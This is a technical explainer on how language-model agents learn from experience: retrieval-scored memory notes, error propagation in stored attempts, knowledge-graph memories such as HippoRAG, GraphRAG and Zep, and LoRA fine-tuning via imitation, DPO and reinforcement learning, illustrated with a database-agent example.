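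The gains look larger when the agents went through the same tasks ten times, with the average rising from 63.1% to 77.2%, but some of that is memorisation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 35.7% to 57.0%, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent remembering solutions to particular questions. The agent did just as well on this exam when it could use only feedback from its own earlier attempts at each question. Notes from other questions did not help further, because the questions have so little in common.

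### RetroAgent: giving neglected notes a chance

If the agent happens to fail the first time it reads a good note, the note's learned value drops and the harness stops retrieving it, so later successes can't raise its value. A gambler choosing between slot machines has the same problem, because a machine that paid nothing on the first try may still be the best one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, borrow a standard answer to the gambler's problem, which is to add a bonus for options that have had few tries. Their system discards entries with a similarity below 0.4 and scores the others by

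$$S = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\left(u + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n, 1)}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is similarity and $u$ is past usefulness, which starts at 0.5 and changes after each use in the same way as MemRL's value. The system has retrieved this entry $n$ times, out of $N$ retrievals in total. In this formula $\alpha$ is the weight on similarity, and $\kappa = 1$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the harness has retrieved the cents note 20 times, the music note 8 times and the dates note twice, so $N$ is 30. The bonuses are then 0.41, 0.65 and 1.30. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the cents note scores 1.16, the music note 0.88 and the dates note 1.44, so the harness picks the dates note for a question about prices. The dates note doesn't help with question 12, but trying it gives the harness evidence of how useful the note is, and the note's bonus shrinks with each use.

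RetroAgent also trains the model's weights while it collects lessons, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues could compare ways of choosing notes under the same training. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, the model succeeded on 74.7% of tasks after training with no notes, 70.1% with notes chosen by similarity, and 69.5% with notes chosen by similarity and usefulness. Adding the bonus raised the last figure to 78.6%.

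Results for the two versions without the bonus varied widely over three runs, so it is uncertain whether they did worse than using no notes. The version with the bonus did better and varied less. It also retrieved notes more evenly, using most of them about five times, whereas similarity alone retrieved many notes more than 15 times.

This evidence comes from a model whose weights were changing, during a training run long enough that a few wasted attempts hardly mattered. The database agent has just 40 questions, so its bonus probably has to be much smaller.

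The same paper shows that MemRL has limits with weak models. On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 16.9% of the time on its own, 21.4% with MemRL and 42.7% with Reflexion, which lets a model retry the same task. An agent can only collect good experience if it sometimes succeeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose stronger models for harder benchmarks because a model with a success rate of about 4% gave them too little to learn from.

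### How stored mistakes spread

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this experience-following. Retrieval works because of this, but agents will also follow bad examples.

They tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks from network traffic. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and 2,400 tasks. The researchers varied only which of its own attempts each agent stored. These are the success rates, in per cent:

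| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that an AI judge approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing in all three cases, though only barely for network attacks. To test whether stored errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its old outputs with correct ones. The gap between the original agent and this corrected version widened over time when every attempt was stored, but closed when selection was strict. This is good evidence that the agent was copying its own errors and passing them on.

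The database agent could easily do the same. Suppose it reports an average in cents as if it were dollars and stores the attempt. When a similar question comes up, the agent retrieves that attempt, copies the query, and stores the mistake a second time. After a few more rounds, all K of the nearest entries may contain the same mistake.

ReasoningBank, described earlier, still worked well with a judge that was right only 70% of the time, but the driving agent did worse with an AI judge than with no new memories. One likely reason is that ReasoningBank stores short lessons, while these agents stored whole attempts as examples to imitate. Another is that the judging errors in the ReasoningBank test were random.

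Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting entries. One removed entries that the agent had seldom retrieved recently, and the other removed entries that it had used several times with poor results. With strict checking but no deletion, the health-records agent had 1,012 entries and an accuracy of 38.9%. Removing seldom-retrieved entries cut the store to 302 and left accuracy at 39.0%. Removing entries with poor results raised accuracy to 42.7%, and using both rules raised it to 42.9% with only 248 entries.

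How well deletion works depends on how accurately entries are judged. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% with strict checking, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the AI judge also decided which track records were poor. An inaccurate judge can delete good entries as well as let bad ones in.

Deleting rarely used entries is also the opposite of RetroAgent's policy, which is to try them more often. An entry may be rarely used because it is useless or because the search has always ranked another entry just above it, and the usage count alone doesn't show which.

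### How much to retrieve, and when

The best K depends on what the entries contain. Lewis and colleagues found that one variant of the Wikipedia system gave better answers as it retrieved more passages, while another did best with 10. Agents tend to use fewer entries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared one, three and five entries on part of Humanity's Last Exam and got the best results with three, because one gave too little guidance and five distracted the model. The agents in the study of stored mistakes used between one and four.

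The length of retrieved entries matters as much as their number. The harness resends the full prompt at every step, so an entry retrieved at the start is included each time. Over ten steps, three records of past attempts at 2,000 tokens each add 60,000 tokens, while three lessons at 60 tokens each add 1,800.

Retrieval can also be slow. In a test by Li and colleagues, a small model working alone solved 24.3% of competition mathematics problems and took 0.85 seconds per problem. With each of three experience stores, it solved between 28.3% and 32.0% but took about four seconds per problem. The delay comes largely from extra calls to a language model, which some systems make to summarise or rewrite what they retrieve. The search itself is rarely the cause, since comparing embeddings takes milliseconds, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out.

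Methods also differ in when they search. MemRL and RetroAgent search once, using the task description. Luo and colleagues' formula for an agent's next action allows a new search at every step, based on what the agent has just seen. This could help the database agent. Nothing in the wording of question 12 suggests a problem with units, but once the agent has looked at a few rows and found a cable priced at 1999, a new search would be much more likely to find the note about cents.

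Searching only once has another drawback in long tasks, because an old attempt may fit the opening instruction but go wrong several steps later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think this is why learned values help more in longer tasks. Their system beat MemP, an earlier memory system without such values, by 6.2 points on household chores and 2.5 on writing code, counting every task solved at least once. However, searching at every step adds text each time and increases the chance of retrieving something irrelevant. A sensible compromise might be to search at the start, and again only after an error or a surprising result.

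Similarity filters are good at keeping out entries from a different field. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues merged a store of database experience with one about operating systems, success on database tasks stayed at 96.0% and on operating-system tasks fell only from 78.8% to 78.4%. Without the filter and the z-scores, questions that agents had previously got right made up 7.3% of their failures on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 4.1% for the full system.

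A filter helps much less against an entry that is nearly relevant. The music note passes any reasonable threshold for a question about electronics prices. A better note, such as one that begins "For Musical Instruments only", would protect the agent.

### Memory that people can read and remove

Since the experience is ordinary text, a person can open the store, find the music note and add those four words. The agent's next search will pick up the change without any training. Lewis and colleagues considered this a main advantage of their design and tested it by swapping one index for another. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With an index of Wikipedia from 2016, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with an index from 2018, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the year didn't match, its accuracy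 was only 12% in one test and 4% in the other.

One model can also use text written by another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the notes that Gemini 3 Pro had written on Humanity's Last Exam, and Qwen's score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. They conclude that the notes contain problem-solving patterns that any model can use. But Gemini had practised on all the exam's questions, and the researchers attribute Gemini's improvement to memorised solutions, so Qwen may largely have been reading the answers.

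The low scores with the wrong index also show how much this kind of learning depends on the store. If someone deletes the database agent's notes after question 39, it will start question 40 with nothing it learned from the earlier questions. RetroAgent depends less on its store because training also changes the model's weights. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues switched off retrieval after training, its success rate on WebShop fell from 82.3% to 77.1%, still well above the 66.9% that the same model reached with ordinary training.

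## Storing experience as a knowledge graph

Similarity search scores each note separately, so it can miss one that matters only because of what another note says. Suppose the database agent has to report on the prices of well-reviewed electronics. It needs to know which table holds the Electronics reviews and what unit Electronics prices are in. Its store contains these notes:

- From question 1: "Electronics reviews are in `g2_reviews`."
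- From question 2: "The Electronics price is in the column `prc`."
- From question 3: "`prc` is in whole cents."
- From question 7: "Office Products prices are in dollars."

If the harness retrieves three notes, they will probably be those from questions 1, 2 and 7, because the first two mention Electronics and the last is about the unit of a price. The agent also needs the note from question 3, but that note mentions neither electronics nor prices, so it may well rank last. Without it, the agent can find the reviews but may treat the prices as dollars.

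A knowledge graph links the notes through the things they mention. The second and third notes both mention `prc`, so a search that starts from Electronics can reach `prc` and then "whole cents". A second text search for `prc` would also find the missing note, but the agent would have to realise it needed to run one. Adding the word "Electronics" to the note would help too, but whoever writes a note can't anticipate every future question.

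### Building the graph

A language model reads each piece of text and writes the facts in it as triples, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them. Zep's *Context Graph overview*, the documentation for a commercial memory service, gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes". The four notes about the database produce these triples:

| Source | Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
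| Question 1 | Electronics | has reviews in | `g2_reviews` |
| Question 2 | Electronics | has its price in | `prc` |
| Question 3 | `prc` | is in | whole cents |
| Question 7 | Office Products | has prices in | dollars |

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to list the names in each passage and then write triples, which could also include things without a proper name. One collection of 11,656 passages produced about 107,000 different triples, or roughly nine per passage.

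The system then has to deal with duplicate names. If one log mentions "Electronics" and another "the electronics category", a search that starts from one name will miss the facts attached to the other. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that merges names only when they match exactly. HippoRAG keeps both names but links them if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses embeddings and a word search to find possible duplicates, then asks a language model whether they are the same thing.

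A system can also merge names that refer to different things. After the migration, `prc` and `prc_v2` look like two names for one column, but merging them would mix the old prices with the new ones.

Each triple should also keep a link to the text it came from. In Zep these links work in both directions, from a fact to the original message and from a message to every fact drawn from it. If the agent doubts that `prc` is in cents, it can check whether the claim came from a confirmed answer or a guess. Rasmussen and colleagues did not test how much these links help. Finally, the system can date each fact, which is the main feature of Zep's design.

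### Following relations from a question

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys methods for searching a knowledge graph of an agent's experience. One method starts from a few anchor entities and follows their relations to collect the part of the graph relevant to the task.

For the question about electronics, the harness matches the name "Electronics" to an entity in the graph. It follows the relations one step to `g2_reviews` and `prc`, then a second step to "whole cents". The harness then writes the facts as text: "Electronics has reviews in `g2_reviews`. Electronics has its price in `prc`. `prc` is in whole cents." The model reads these sentences like any other retrieved note, so it needs no special training to use a graph.

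Following every relation in a larger graph quickly returns too much. If each entity has 50 relations, two steps can lead to about 2,500 facts, most of them irrelevant, so the system needs a way to rank them.

### HippoRAG: ranking by a random walk

HippoRAG uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains it as a random walk that regularly restarts from the same place. The more often the walk visits an entity in the long run, the higher that entity ranks. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) gives the formula for one step:

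$$\mathbf{v}^{(k+1)} = (1-d)\,\mathbf{e}_s + d\,\mathbf{v}^{(k)}\mathbf{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^{(k)}$ lists the probability of being at each entity after $k$ steps, and $\mathbf{e}_s$ gives the starting probabilities, which are zero except for entities in the question. The matrix $\mathbf{T}$ holds the probability of moving from each entity to each of its neighbours. At every step the walk continues with probability $d$, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5, and otherwise returns to the start.

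In the database example, the walk starts at Electronics and can cross relations in either direction:

| | Electronics | `g2_reviews` | `prc` | whole cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.688 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| After many steps | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.044 |

In step 1, half the probability returns to Electronics and the rest is split between its two neighbours. `prc` also has two neighbours, so in step 2 a quarter of its 0.250 goes to "whole cents" (half for continuing the walk, times half for choosing that direction). The probabilities then converge.

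HippoRAG ranks the original notes by adding up the probabilities of the entities each one mentions. The note from question 2 scores 0.800, the note from question 1 scores 0.778 and the note about cents scores 0.222. The Office note scores 0 because no path leads to it from Electronics, so a search for three notes now returns the right three.

HippoRAG also divides each entity's starting weight by the number of passages that mention it, so common entities get less weight. If a question mentions both Electronics, which appears in 20 notes, and `vrf`, which appears in two, the walk will start from `vrf` ten times as often.

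Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions that need facts from more than one passage. They measured what share of the necessary passages appeared in the first five results, in per cent, and compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, a strong search method based on embeddings:

| Question set | ColBERTv2 | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2 | 89.1 |
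| HotpotQA | 79.3 | 77.7 |

HippoRAG's large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is partly due to the dataset's questions, which centre on named entities and so suit a graph. HippoRAG found every necessary passage for 75.7% of those questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. On HotpotQA, where questions depend less on combining passages, HippoRAG did slightly worse than ColBERTv2.

Replacing the random walk with a simpler ranking rule, which gave some weight to each starting entity's direct neighbours, lowered the average across the three sets from 72.9% to 59.2%. HippoRAG's accuracy was similar to or better than that of IRCoT, a method that searches repeatedly and uses a language model to decide what to look for next, and HippoRAG answered 6 to 13 times faster.

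One weakness is that the chances of moving between entities stay the same for every question. A walk from Electronics is as likely to go to the table of reviews as to the price column, even if the question is only about prices. *Breaking the Static Graph* proposes adjusting the links to suit each question.

### GraphRAG: summaries of clusters

A random walk needs somewhere to start. If a user asks "What is inconsistent about this database?", the question names no entity that would lead to the answer, and no single note contains it. GraphRAG addresses such questions by summarising the whole graph in advance:

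1. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into clusters of closely connected entities, and divides those into smaller clusters.
2. A language model writes a summary of each of the smallest clusters, then works upwards, using these summaries where the full details of a larger cluster would not fit.
3. When a question arrives, the model answers it from each batch of summaries separately and rates each partial answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness.
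4. The system drops answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest.

For the database agent, one cluster might contain Electronics, `g2_reviews`, `prc` and whole cents, while another covers Musical Instruments and its tables. Summaries of the two clusters can show the model that their units and tables differ.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. For each collection, one language model generated 125 broad questions, and another compared the systems' answers. GraphRAG and a similar method without a graph beat ordinary RAG on comprehensiveness in 72% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the version and the collection. Ordinary RAG gave more direct answers in every comparison.

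Most of this advantage seems to have come from reading the whole collection rather than from the graph. The method without a graph applied steps 3 and 4 to the original text instead of to summaries, and GraphRAG's better versions won only 57% of comparisons against it on the podcasts and 64% on the news. Both methods averaged between 31 and 34 factual claims per answer, with no statistically significant difference between them, while ordinary RAG averaged 25 to 27.

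With the graph, the model could answer using only the summaries of the largest podcast clusters, which meant reading about 27,000 tokens per question instead of a million. But building the podcast graph took 281 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, so the method makes most sense when people will ask many broad questions about the same material.

### Zep: facts with dates

Zep was designed for conversations, in which facts often change. Each relation has four timestamps. Two give the period when the fact was true, and the other two record when the system stored the fact and when it marked the fact as out of date.

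Suppose the agent stores "the current Electronics price is in `prc`" on 1 March, the database changes on 10 March, and the agent finds out on 12 March. Zep can record that the fact stopped being true on the 10th and that the change was discovered on the 12th. A person reviewing the agent's work then knows to recheck any prices it reported between those dates. However, Zep has to get the date of the change from the text. If no announcement or log gives that date, Zep may only be able to record when the agent noticed.

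When a new relation arrives, a language model compares it with related ones. If two contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep keeps the older one for reference but marks it as ending when the new one begins. This rule always favours newer information, which would be a mistake for the incomplete `verified_status` column in the database example.

To answer a question, Zep combines searches by embedding, by words and along the graph's relations. It returns each fact with the dates between which it was true. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during the search itself. An old fact can therefore take up a place in the results, and the agent has to notice from the dates that it no longer applies.

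On Deep Memory Retrieval, a test of recall from past conversations, Zep scored 94.8%, against 93.4% for the earlier system MemGPT. Rasmussen and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 18.5% over their baselines on LongMemEval, which they consider a harder and more realistic test. They work for the company that sells Zep. Both tests measure memory of conversations, so they don't show whether an agent gets better at a task by storing its attempts in a graph.

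### AriGraph: building the graph while acting

Zep stores original messages in one part of the graph and the facts drawn from them in another. Rasmussen and colleagues took this idea partly from AriGraph, a system that Anokhin and colleagues introduced in 2024 for agents that play text adventure games. In these games, the agent reads a description of a room, types an action and reads what happens.

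AriGraph updates its graph after every observation. If the agent reads that a key is on the kitchen table, a language model adds a triple for the key's location. If the agent then picks up the key, the model replaces that triple with one recording that the agent has the key. The graph also keeps each observation as an episode linked to its triples. Before choosing its next action, the agent retrieves the facts connected to its goal and the episodes in which they appeared.

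The database agent could do the same during its 15 exploratory queries. A list of tables would give it the first entities, and a query on `g2_reviews` would add the columns. When it sees a cable priced at 1999, it could link `prc` to "whole cents" without waiting for someone to mark the answer. Updating the graph this way helps within a long task as well as between tasks, because the agent doesn't have to search its transcript for something it saw 200 steps ago. But the agent also stores facts before anyone has confirmed them. If the cable really costs $1,999, every later step that relies on the graph will use the wrong unit.

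### When a graph beats ordinary search

Most careful comparisons of graphs with ordinary RAG use documents, so they are only indirect evidence about agents' experience. They do show which kinds of question benefit. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) tested both on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. One graph method started from entities related to the question, and the other used summaries of clusters. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

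| Type of question | Ordinary RAG | Graph, from entities | Graph, from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an answer from several articles | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| Comparing articles | 57.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Order of events | 30.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| No answer in the articles | 96.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 |
| All questions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 64.4 |

The overall scores are close, but the results differ widely by type of question. On questions about the order of events, the graph methods beat ordinary RAG by 19.9 and 22.6 points. Ordinary RAG did better at inference, and much better at recognising when the articles contained no answer. The version with summaries failed on about four in five unanswerable questions, perhaps because a broad summary nearly always contains something that looks relevant.

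That failure could mislead the database agent. Musical Instruments has no table of categories, so when asked about music categories, the agent should report that or look for another source. If the graph supplies related facts about Office categories, the agent may write a query for a table that doesn't exist.

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with questions about novels and medicine. For simple factual questions about the novels, ordinary RAG found 83.2% of the necessary evidence, and graphs tended to add related but redundant material. Graphs did better as questions required more connections between distant passages. For creative tasks that drew on a whole collection, one graph method found more of the relevant evidence, but ordinary RAG returned less irrelevant material.

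A graph also costs more to build, because a language model has to read all the text before the first question arrives. Ordinary RAG only needs to compute embeddings. *Realize What Matters* (2026), which used HippoRAG's successor as a baseline, divided one collection into chunks of about 8,000 tokens and another into chunks of 3,000 to limit the number of extraction calls. Longer chunks save money, but Edge and colleagues, who used chunks of 600 tokens for GraphRAG, warn that they make the model miss more of what appears near the beginning of each chunk.

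A graph is probably unnecessary for the database task, because the agent learns only a few dozen facts in 40 questions and the harness could put all of them in the prompt. A graph would be more useful at a company with thousands of tables, where the agent can't read every note and one table's meaning often depends on another's.

### Anthropic's linked wiki

A wiki is a looser structure than a knowledge graph. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry foundation, describes a version in which a language model maintains linked pages of ordinary text, while the source documents remain separate. The pages can include explanations and exceptions that would not fit in a triple. But a link usually shows that two pages are related, not how, so a program can't follow "has its price in" from one page to the next.

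In November 2026, Anthropic published a test of such a wiki on company documents. The collection contained 350,000 documents with about 420 million tokens, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Claude built the wiki during "dreaming", offline sessions in which it reviews and reorganises stored material.

Anthropic then asked Claude Opus 5 to answer 25 questions and scored the answers against a list of criteria. Answers met 61% of the criteria when the model had both the wiki and a search tool, and 53% when it had only search. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The gain is useful, but 25 questions are too few to estimate precisely how large it would be elsewhere.

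The wiki took many dreaming sessions to become useful. Scores on the document questions rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. 杨 seems to mean that the 48% is for the wiki without search. If so, even the mature wiki did slightly worse than search alone, and using both worked best. That would make sense, since a wiki can show how documents are related while search recovers details that the wiki left out.

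Results also depended on whether the facts were spread across several documents. On questions about mergers that required facts from several documents, Lorica reports that answers met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. Park's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports no clear benefit from the wiki in another task, where a single document usually held the answer. Knowledge graphs follow the same pattern, since their connections help when the answer depends on them and otherwise add expense.

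Some wikis grew larger than the documents they were meant to organise. When several agents updated a shared table of contract terms at the same time, they preserved only 41 of the 57 required facts. A new version with one page per contract, quoting the terms word for word, kept all 57.

### What a graph loses

A missing or mistaken triple can break a path even if the original note is correct. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues traced most of HippoRAG's errors to the extraction of names and triples. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with REBEL, an older program built for extraction, the average share of necessary passages found fell from 72.9% to 58.4%. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 72.5%, so a better model didn't automatically produce a better graph. They also found extraction less consistent in long documents than in short ones, which is worrying for agents because their logs can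 be very long.

Even accurate extraction discards detail. An agent might write "`prc` seems to be in cents, judging by one cable", and the graph might keep only "`prc` is in whole cents", losing both the doubt and the evidence. Edge and colleagues saw a related problem in GraphRAG, whose answers were not consistently better than those of ordinary RAG at helping readers understand a topic and judge it for themselves, apparently because readers needed specific examples, quotations and citations. They suggest changing the extraction instructions to preserve more of these details. Returning the original passages along with the facts, as HippoRAG does, would also help.

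Some designs make the graph easier to keep up to date than others. HippoRAG can add new triples without changing the rest, though its developers had not tested it on much larger collections. GraphRAG's summaries can go out of date when someone adds material to their clusters. Zep also groups entities into clusters, and puts each new entity in the cluster where most of its neighbours are. This is quick, but the clusters gradually become less accurate, so Zep has to rebuild them from time to time.

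Skills are harder to store this way than facts. A skill such as "look at a few rows, work out the unit, then convert before averaging" depends on the order of the steps and on what the agent sees along the way. The triple "price column requires unit check" leaves out the method. Some systems avoid this by linking larger pieces of experience. G-Memory, one of the systems in the survey of graph-based memory, connects general strategies to the detailed logs behind them, so an agent can retrieve both. The database agent could likewise store its whole `electronics_dollars` program and link it to `prc`. The skill would still be in the code, and the graph would help the agent find the program and see which column it depends on.

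## Training experience into the weights with LoRA

Notes and graphs help only if the harness finds the right entry, and the model has to read that entry again for every task. Fine-tuning removes both steps by changing the model. Engineers train the model further on a small set of text chosen for one purpose. For the database agent, the text could be questions and the queries that answered them correctly.

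At each point in this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. If enough examples contain `AVG(prc) / 100`, the model starts to write the division without a note about it.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned copy takes as much storage as the original model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, that is 350 GB per copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights instead.

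### What an adapter contains

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA leaves an original matrix $W$ unchanged, and the model uses this sum in its place:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so their product has the same shape as $W$. Engineers choose the rank $r$, which is usually small, and the constant $\alpha$, which scales the product added to $W$.

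A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each. Training therefore adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count.

The drawback is that the rank limits which matrices $BA$ can be. At rank 1, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of $A$, which is a single row. If $B$ is the column (1, 2, 3) and $A$ is the row (4, 0, 1), the rows of $BA$ are (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 3). At rank 16, $BA$ is a sum of 16 such matrices. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly needs low-rank changes. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 in tests that included turning questions into SQL.

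Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

### Merging, swapping and removing adapters

After training, engineers can merge the adapter into the model by calculating $W'$ once and storing it. The merged model runs as fast as the original. They can later subtract the adapter's update from $W'$ to recover $W$, then add a different adapter for another task.

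Developers can also keep the adapter separate from the base model. A server can then hold one copy of the base model and many adapters, and use a different adapter for each request in a batch, which is difficult once an adapter has been merged into the model's weights. In one setup that Hu and colleagues describe, an adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB. Storing the base model with a hundred of these adapters would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies of the model.

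A company could therefore keep one adapter for each database and return to an earlier version if a new one works badly. But it can only remove an adapter as a whole, so it can't simply delete the lesson about cents and keep the others.

### Imitating successful attempts

LoRA limits which numbers training can change, but it doesn't determine what the model learns from. The simplest way to use experience is to have the model imitate successful trajectories. The program writes out each one as a chat, with the agent's actions as the model's turns and the observations as the user's turns. It then minimises this loss:

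$$L = -\sum_k m_k \log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})$ is the probability that the model gives token $t_k$ after reading the tokens before it. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for the rest. In the log of a successful attempt at question 3, the queries and the final answer count towards the loss, while the question and the query results serve only as context. The model learns to divide by 100 after seeing a cable priced at 1999, but not to predict that price.

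The successes can come from an expert or from the agent itself. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both on WebShop, a simulated shop. Llama-2-7B-Chat earned an average reward of 17.9 out of 100 without training, 48.4 after training on its own successful attempts, and 63.1 after training on successful expert attempts.

Imitation can work very well on familiar kinds of task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen 2.5-7B to do household chores in ALFWorld, using successful attempts by a program with hand-written rules. The model then completed 94.1% of the test tasks, compared with 89.6% for the program. One likely reason is that the training data left out the program's failures. However, the test tasks closely resembled the practice ones, and LoRA did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task.

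A model trained by imitation learns nothing from failed attempts, because the program discards them. It also learns to write the unnecessary queries in a messy success unless someone edits them out before training.

### Preferring a success to a failure

Preference training uses a good and a bad attempt at the same task. Song and colleagues developed a version called ETO, for exploration-based trajectory optimisation:

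1. The model first learns to imitate expert trajectories.
2. It attempts each training task once.
3. The program pairs the model's attempt with the expert's attempt at the same task, and drops the pair if they earned the same reward.
4. The program trains the model to prefer the better attempt in each pair.
5. The model attempts the tasks again, which gives new pairs for another round.

Step 4 uses a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one pair, it is

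$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right)$$

The task is $u$, the better attempt is $e_w$ and the worse one is $e_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely an attempt has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

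At the start of a round both fractions are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the better attempt twice as likely and the worse one half as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Song and colleagues used for ALFWorld, the expression in brackets becomes $\log 2$. Applying $\sigma$ gives two thirds, so the loss falls to $-\log(2/3)$, or about 0.41.

This can isolate the cause of a failure if the two attempts are similar enough. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the shared actions cancel out and only the difference, such as dividing by 100, affects the loss. In practice, the expert and the model usually diverge early. Training then lowers the probability of the model's correct choice of the `g2_reviews` table along with that of its mistake about cents.

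Song and colleagues compared ETO with imitation alone and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains directly on the reward. These are average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Tasks | Imitation | PPO | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar variations | 67.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar variations | 60.0 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
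| ALFWorld, new variations | 67.2 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

ETO's biggest improvement was on new variations of ScienceWorld tasks, such as boiling lead after practising with water. This suggests that the agent learned something more general from its failures than how to redo the practice tasks.

With ETO, scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then fell. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds made the agent worse than it was after imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to the model overfitting the fixed set of expert attempts. Without the imitation stage, ETO lowered the average reward on WebShop from 17.9 to 12.5.

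They also tried comparing individual actions instead of whole attempts. The reward fell to 8.3 with the same settings and reached 62.8 with gentler ones, slightly below imitation alone. The labels for each action were probably unreliable because they were based only on the final reward.

ETO's advantage may also depend on the model and the quality of the imitation stage. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues cite other researchers' results, in which Qwen 2.5-7B completed 79.9% of ALFWorld tasks with ETO and 80.7% with imitation alone. Their own imitation baseline scored much higher than either, although differences in set-up make the comparison rough.

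### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The version in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group. Training then tries to increase

$$\sum_t \frac{p_{\text{learner}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}}\,\text{Adv}_t$$

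The fraction compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that made the attempt.

Suppose the database agent tries question 3 four times and scores 0.87, 0.80, 0 and 0. The average is about 0.42, so the advantages are roughly 0.45, 0.38, −0.42 and −0.42. Training makes both successful attempts more likely, and slightly favours the one that used fewer queries. It makes both failed attempts less likely, but applies the same penalty to every token in a failed attempt, regardless of which ones caused the failure.

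The model therefore learns from a failure only by comparing it with a better attempt. If all four attempts score zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. ETO could still learn from those failures if it could pair them with an expert's success.

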